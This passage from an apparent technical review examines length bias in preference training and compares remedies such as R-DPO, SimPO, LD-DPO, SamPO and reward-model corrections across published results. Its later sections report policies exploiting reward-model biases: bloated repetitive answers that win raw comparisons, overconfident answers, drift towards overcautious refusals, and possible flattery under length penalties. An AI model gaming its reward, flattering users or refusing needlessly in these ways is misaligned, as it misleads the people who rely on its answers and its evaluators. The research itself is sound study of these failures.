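To check these results, Chen and colleagues built four-answer preference tables from the human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset and simulated 3,000 rounds on them. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\omega/\beta$ produced stronger oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and less variety in the 4,924 consistently ranked ones. The researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which makes cycles more likely than a single overall judgment would. The simulations treat each answer separately and involve no language model, so they don't test the effects of shared parameters.

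### Length growth over three rounds of training

The same pattern appears in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of these methods, SPPO and GPO, ran for three rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote several answers per prompt and a learned model compared them. GPO then fits the change in log-probability since the previous round to the resulting scores, and SPPO works similarly, so the reference point moves with the policy.

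Umer and colleagues made the comparisons with one of two learned models, either an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score, or a general preference model, which compares answers along several dimensions and can represent cyclic preferences. Each cell in the table gives AlpacaEval results after the third round, first for the reward model and then for the general preference model.

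| Method and size of the learned model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 2,136 / 2,498 | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% |
| SPPO, 8B | 1,948 / 2,385 | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% |
| GPO, 2B | 2,151 / 2,582 | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% |
| GPO, 8B | 1,969 / 3,249 | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% |

(The paper gives the lengths in tokens, but they are probably characters, which is what AlpacaEval normally reports. Training limited answers to 512 tokens.)

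In every row, the more expressive general preference model led to longer answers, a higher raw win rate and a lower length-controlled win rate. Three rounds with it produced much longer answers and a slightly lower length-controlled win rate than ordinary offline DPO, which reached 40.3% with an average length of 1,837. Both kinds of learned model went through the same three rounds, so the moving reference point cannot explain the difference between them, though it may have amplified whatever preference for length each model had.

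The same general preference model did not always lead to long answers. Umer and colleagues' own method samples new answers at every step, keeps a KL penalty towards a reference model, and rescales each dimension of the preference separately so that none can dominate. It also shifts weight away from any dimension that starts to account for too much of the variation. With the 8B preference model, its answers had an average length of 1,600 and its length-controlled win rate was 56.5%. When they rescaled all the dimensions together, the average length rose to 2,104 and the win rate fell by about four points. Both versions used fresh samples and a KL penalty, so these were not enough to keep answers at 1,600.

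### Does on-policy training favour nearby solutions by itself?

On-policy training might stay close to the reference model even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among the many policies that solve a task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the starting model. If this held for preference training, it would solve much of the non-uniqueness problem.

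They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or with GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the scores of those trained by supervised fine-tuning fell. The forward KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model had forgotten. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a fit of $R^2 = 0.96$ for this relationship, but that figure comes from a small network trained on images of digits, and the fit for the language models was $R^2 = 0.71$.

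To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions, which differed in whether the data came from the model itself and whether training used wrong answers. Both on-policy methods stayed close to the starting model. SimPO, an offline preference method that contrasts correct answers with wrong ones from another model, drifted about as far as supervised fine-tuning did. So the source of the samples mattered more than whether training used wrong answers.

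Their theorem shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the least reverse KL divergence among all those that always earn a reward of 1. If every answer has its own parameter, this policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. In the three-answer example, if medium and long are correct and short is wrong, the two correct answers earn the same reward despite their different lengths, and the policy gives them 50% each.

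A learned preference reward rarely produces such ties. Suppose it scores a short answer 0, a medium one 0.2 and a long one 0.4. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only the long answer, and no policy closer to the starting model earns the same reward. With a KL penalty, the optimum is unique, and a perfect optimiser would reach it wherever the samples came from. The theorem therefore does not extend to preference rewards, and the experiments used only rewards for correctness.

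Sampling can still slow a policy from moving towards strange answers, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. This protects somewhat against answers with a tiny reference probability, but long answers are not rare. In the stopping example, 13% of the original model's answers already exceed 160 tokens, twice the average. A reward that favours length will reinforce these from the first step.

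The large increases in length that Singhal and colleagues saw under PPO, and Mahmoud and colleagues under rubric rewards, both came from on-policy training.

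## Which changes to training hold length down, and what do they cost?

Developers have tried adding a length penalty to the loss, scoring answers per token, ignoring some of the longer answer's tokens, and removing the influence of length from the reward model. Most of these changes take only a few lines of code. Most of the evidence for them comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

### A length penalty in the DPO loss

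Park and colleagues go back to the RLHF objective and subtract a charge of $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $r(y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(y)$. Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z$$

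The raters' choices still depend on $r$ alone, because the charge comes from the developer. So $r$ goes into the Bradley-Terry model as it did for DPO. The term with $Z$ cancels within a pair, but the lengths don't:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

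Later papers call this loss R-DPO.

The two lengths are fixed, so training cannot change the new term, but the term does change how much each pair counts. In ordinary DPO, a pair with margin $m$ has a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.50 for every pair at the start. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and answers that differ by 100 tokens, the margin starts at 1 if the preferred answer is longer, which lowers the weight to 0.27, and at −1 if it is shorter, which raises the weight to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one.

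In the three-answer example, let the answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and let $\alpha$ be the penalty per step. With $\beta = 0.1$, the results are as follows.

| Charge $\alpha$ | Medium-to-short ratio | Long answer, a score per answer | Long answer, a weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 7.4 | 24% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 31% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 31% | 9% |

R-DPO, like DPO, trains only on the labelled answers, and the long answer isn't one of them. If the policy has a separate score for each answer, the length penalty therefore doesn't make the long answer any less likely. It affects the long answer only if the policy generalises by length. The penalty can also override the raters' preferences. At 0.2 it cancels their preference for the medium answer over the short one, and at 0.3 the policy favours the short answer.

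R-DPO moves the set of optimal policies without narrowing it. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives a policy that minimises the R-DPO loss. Every minimiser of the R-DPO loss arises this way. The long answer can still have any probability below 100%.

$\alpha$ has to be chosen by trial and error. In the stopping example, where a four-token gap doubles the average length at $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.00063 per token would cancel the growth exactly, and a penalty of 0.01 would cut answers from 80 tokens to about 10. Park and colleagues used 0.01 on the Helpful and Harmless conversations, and their models still wrote slightly more than before training. Either training stops far short of the optimum, or much of the extra length comes with content that labellers preferred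 for other reasons.

At a fixed $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate, which rose slightly on the conversations and fell slightly on the Reddit summaries. Holding the win rate steady with shorter answers is a good result because the judge, GPT-4, favours long ones. The gains are clearer at equal length, where penalised models with a small $\beta$ had win rates close to 20% higher on the conversations and 15% higher on the summaries than ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. After two epochs on the conversations, the penalised model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

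Results on other models are mixed. When Lu and colleagues trained the 13B Tülu 2 model with R-DPO, its answers averaged 250 tokens, compared with 372 under DPO and 262 before training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.4%, below DPO's 15.0%. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the same penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 27.4%.

### The penalty in repeated rounds

Length control matters more when training runs in rounds, because answers can grow longer with each round. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat 3.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. The first round used existing answers ranked by GPT-4 and had no length penalty. In each later round, they generated two answers per prompt with the current policy and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to pick the preferred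 one. They then trained on these pairs using R-DPO, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and the current policy as the reference model.

| | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, no length penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

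(The paper's text gives 12% for the last figure, which contradicts its table.) Without the penalty, the answers became nearly three times as long and contained meaningless repetition, yet they had the highest raw win rate.

When the reference model is updated between rounds, the length penalties accumulate just as the rewards do, so a constant $\alpha$ can be enough. The new comparisons also narrow the set of policies that fit the preference data, which the penalty alone cannot do.

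The trained model became worse at arithmetic. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% after the two rounds with the penalty. The timing suggests that the penalty removed useful reasoning steps, but those rounds also changed the source of the answers and the labels, and the researchers do not give a GSM8K score for three rounds without the penalty. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%, slightly better than the 20.7% after three penalised rounds.

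### Dividing by length

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and does without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. An answer of 80 tokens with a log-probability of −100 and one of 160 tokens with a log-probability of −200 both average −1.25 per token, so they get the same score.

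*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) offers a justification that starts from infinitely long answers. A model can never finish writing one, but it can give each a tiny probability, and the total probability lost to them can be large. The derivation of DPO has a related gap, because it divides by the sum $Z$, which may be infinite if length has no limit. This happens in the stopping example at $\beta = 0.05$, where each extra token multiplies an answer's reference probability by 79/80 and its reward factor by about 1.013. The product is just above 1, so the terms of the sum never shrink, which is why the model in that example never stops. A reward that averages over tokens and stays within fixed limits avoids the problem.

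Malladi then considers labels from a language model whose reward grows in proportion to length, $r_{\text{LM}}(y) = |y|\,r^*(y)$. Developers want $r^*$, the reward per token. Setting $r^*(y) = \log \pi(y)/|y|$ and putting it into the logistic function gives SimPO's loss without $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy, says it works backwards from the idea of dividing by length, and sees no reason why $r^*$ should obey Bradley-Terry. The sign is also a problem, because an average log-probability is never positive, so multiplying it by length gives a reward that falls as answers get longer. Adding a constant to $r^*$ fixes this without changing the loss, which depends only on differences in $r^*$.

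SimPO changes which policies are optimal, but the optimum is still not unique. In the three-answer example, the labels still give one equation for two unknown probabilities, so they don't determine the long answer's probability. SimPO's loss also responds to a change that DPO's ignores. If both answers in a pair become less probable by the same factor, DPO's margin stays the same, but SimPO's grows when the preferred answer is the longer one, because SimPO divides each answer's drop in log-probability by its number of tokens. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss opposes this drift.

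SimPO's results vary more between reruns than those of any other method here. Li and Xu repeated the best published setup in 2026, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers, ranked by a reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 51.9% and the raw rate from 25.3% to 47.4%. In Lu and colleagues' runs with the 13B Tülu 2 model, SimPO lowered the length-controlled rate from 10.0% to 7.8% and GSM8K accuracy from 40.6% to 29.6%. With Pythia 2.8B on the conversations, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens. Where the dataset's preferred answer offered to provide some links, the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 nevertheless chose SimPO's answers over the supervised model's 79% of the time. On the Reddit task, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and were sometimes ungrammatical, and their win rate was 33%.

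A compromise is to keep the reference model and divide DPO's log-ratios by response length. The Allen Institute for AI used this loss in its open training recipes for Tülu 3 in late 2024 and OLMo 2 in 2025.

### Counting fewer of the longer answer's tokens

Two other methods keep DPO's sum over tokens but reduce the longer answer's contribution. LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer, $\ell$, and gives the rest a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

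$$\log \hat\pi(y) = \sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats, and the preferred answer has 180 tokens and the rejected one 80. Under DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.5. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the extra 100 tokens contribute 2.5 nats instead of 5, so the margin is 0.25.

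SamPO, Lu and colleagues' random sampling of the longer answer's tokens, uses the margin

$$m = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min\big(|y_w|, |y_l|\big)$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, and each token's probability still depends on the whole text before it. In the same example, both answers contribute 80 tokens and the margin is zero.

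Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the average answer length in tokens.

| | Llama2-13B-Chat | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5%, 452 | 38.3%, 326 | 34.1%, 373 |
| DPO | 25.5%, 487 | 40.2%, 393 | 35.6%, 437 |
| R-DPO | 26.3%, 461 | 41.1%, 318 | 38.9%, 365 |
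| SimPO | 26.4%, 471 | 39.1%, 374 | 35.1%, 430 |
| SamPO | 26.1%, 484 | 40.8%, 368 | 37.1%, 399 |
| LD-DPO | 28.2%, 449 | 44.0%, 308 | 40.9%, 356 |

Across these models and three weaker ones that Liu, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, and it had the highest win rate every time. The comparison favors LD-DPO, because they tried ten values of $\kappa$ for each model and reported the best, whereas R-DPO and SimPO each had one fixed setting. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers shortened quickly as $\kappa$ fell from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5, they shortened only slightly and quality declined, which suggests that some of the extra length reflects real preference.

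They also discounted extra tokens in only one of the two answers. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, discounting them only in preferred answers cut the average length from 393 to 352 tokens, and discounting them only in rejected answers cut it to 351. The second result is surprising because a long rejected answer is evidence against length, so discounting its extra tokens should have made answers longer if the loss treats both sides symmetrically, as the stopping example implies. The result favours Liu, Bai and colleagues' view that pushing down long rejected answers does little to teach the model to be brief, though it comes from a single model.

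SamPO's best results come from Lu and colleagues, who proposed it. In their experiments, it raised the length-controlled win rate over DPO from 15.0% to 17.6% for the 13B Tülu 2 model and from 23.2% to 32.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On the UltraFeedback pairs in which the shorter answer always won, SamPO scored 34% for following instructions, compared with 6% for DPO. The gains over DPO are much smaller in the table above. In one of the few tests of a length remedy with human judges and a large model, Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators judge answers from a model based on Qwen1.5-72B as acceptable or incorrect. The acceptable share was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO.

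POET, a 2025 method, cuts the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, which amounts to LD-DPO with $\kappa = 0$. Length still affects the comparison even though the token counts are equal, because the shorter answer includes the point where it stops and the truncated one continues at that point. If longer answers win slightly more often, the policy learns to stop later. In the stopping example, the truncated loss produces answers of about 132 tokens, compared with 160 under DPO and 80 before training.

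LD-DPO and SamPO change which policies are optimal, but neither adds any constraint on unlabelled answers. Truncating the longer answer even enlarges the set of optimal policies, because the loss no longer depends on how that answer continues after the cut.

### Removing length from the reward model

In two-stage RLHF, developers can correct the reward model before training the policy. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to, and uses only the second as the reward. Park and colleagues describe it as the reward-model counterpart of their own penalty. Among the reward models that fit the labels, ODIN rules out those that rely on length in the training data. This changes which policy is optimal, but the training data don't include the long answers that a policy may later write, so the correction may not hold for them.

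Lamparth and colleagues tested how much this gap matters by applying two corrections to the five finished reward models from the GSM8K test described earlier. Huang and colleagues' calibration fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Fein and colleagues' probe finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and the researchers used each reward model to pick one.

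The calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But the correlation within each prompt matters more here, because choosing the best of 64 answers, like reinforcement learning, compares answers to the same prompt. The table gives the within-prompt correlation and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's.

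| Reward model | Correlation, original | Calibrated | With probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

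The calibration made all three Skywork models, which had mildly favored longer responses, favor shorter ones. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better, with small gains on four of the five models, but it failed on AllenAI's model, the only one whose scores already fell with length. Lamparth and colleagues used the same calibration strength for every model, so calibration might do better if the strength were tuned.

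### Over-optimisation with a length penalty

A policy trained with a length penalty still eventually gets worse as it moves further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries with and without Park and colleagues' penalty. In both cases, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The penalised models did better after adjusting for length, but at low KL divergence their win rates were below those of ordinary DPO. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not cure over-optimisation and might make it worse.

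The deficit at low divergence may partly reflect GPT-4's bias towards longer responses when it acts as judge. Longer responses add little KL divergence, so an unpenalised policy can use length to gain wins that a penalised policy has to gain in other ways. The decline at high divergence shows that a policy can also exploit things other than length.

### What the policy exploits instead

Lamparth and colleagues call the shift of optimisation from one bias to another reward bias substitution. A simplified case from their proofs shows how it happens. Suppose that a reward adds up several features of an answer, such as length, confidence and quality, each with weight one, and that these features follow a joint normal distribution under the reference model. Removing length from the reward then changes the optimal policy's average for any other feature $j$ by

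$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

If length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5 in the reference model's answers, so that longer answers tend to be less confident, average confidence rises by half a unit at $\beta = 1$. Quality falls if the longer answers tend to be better.

The relevant covariance is the one under the reference model, but developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, often from other models. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference models for which every score on the fixed set is the same across all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. For one of them, the correction works. For the other three, it improves quality but shifts another feature, lowers quality and shifts another feature, or only lowers quality. Developers have to examine answers from the trained policies to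 tell these cases apart.

Their main experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from a recent Skywork reward model minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They ran 600 steps with four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions that require a written answer (TriviaQA).

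| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the largest length penalty, the model was much less accurate on trivia questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused no such change, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging makes answers longer, and that reward models wrongly score the resulting confident answers as better.

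The fall in accuracy is clearer than its cause. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these answers. An overly strong penalty could have caused much of the drop. They also did not measure whether the model refused more questions. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one dataset, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

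Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues' 2025 rerun of PPO with a length penalty, in which the win rate still declined late in training and the policy drifted towards overcautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected.

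A length penalty can still be worth using. Length is the largest bias that researchers have documented in preference training, and correcting it has almost no downside. Park and colleagues' models won more often at equal length, and Lu and colleagues' annotators preferred the corrected model. The GRPO results also don't rule out a moderate penalty. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the threshold of statistical significance.

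Side effects may still have gone unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training. With five of them, quality fell in at least one reported setting or when Lamparth and colleagues retested the remedy. Twelve others improved the trained policy's answers, but none of those studies checked systematically for changes in other features. The studies of the remaining thirteen did not measure how they affected the quality of a policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the trained policy's answers, and repeating the test with a second reference model from a different family.
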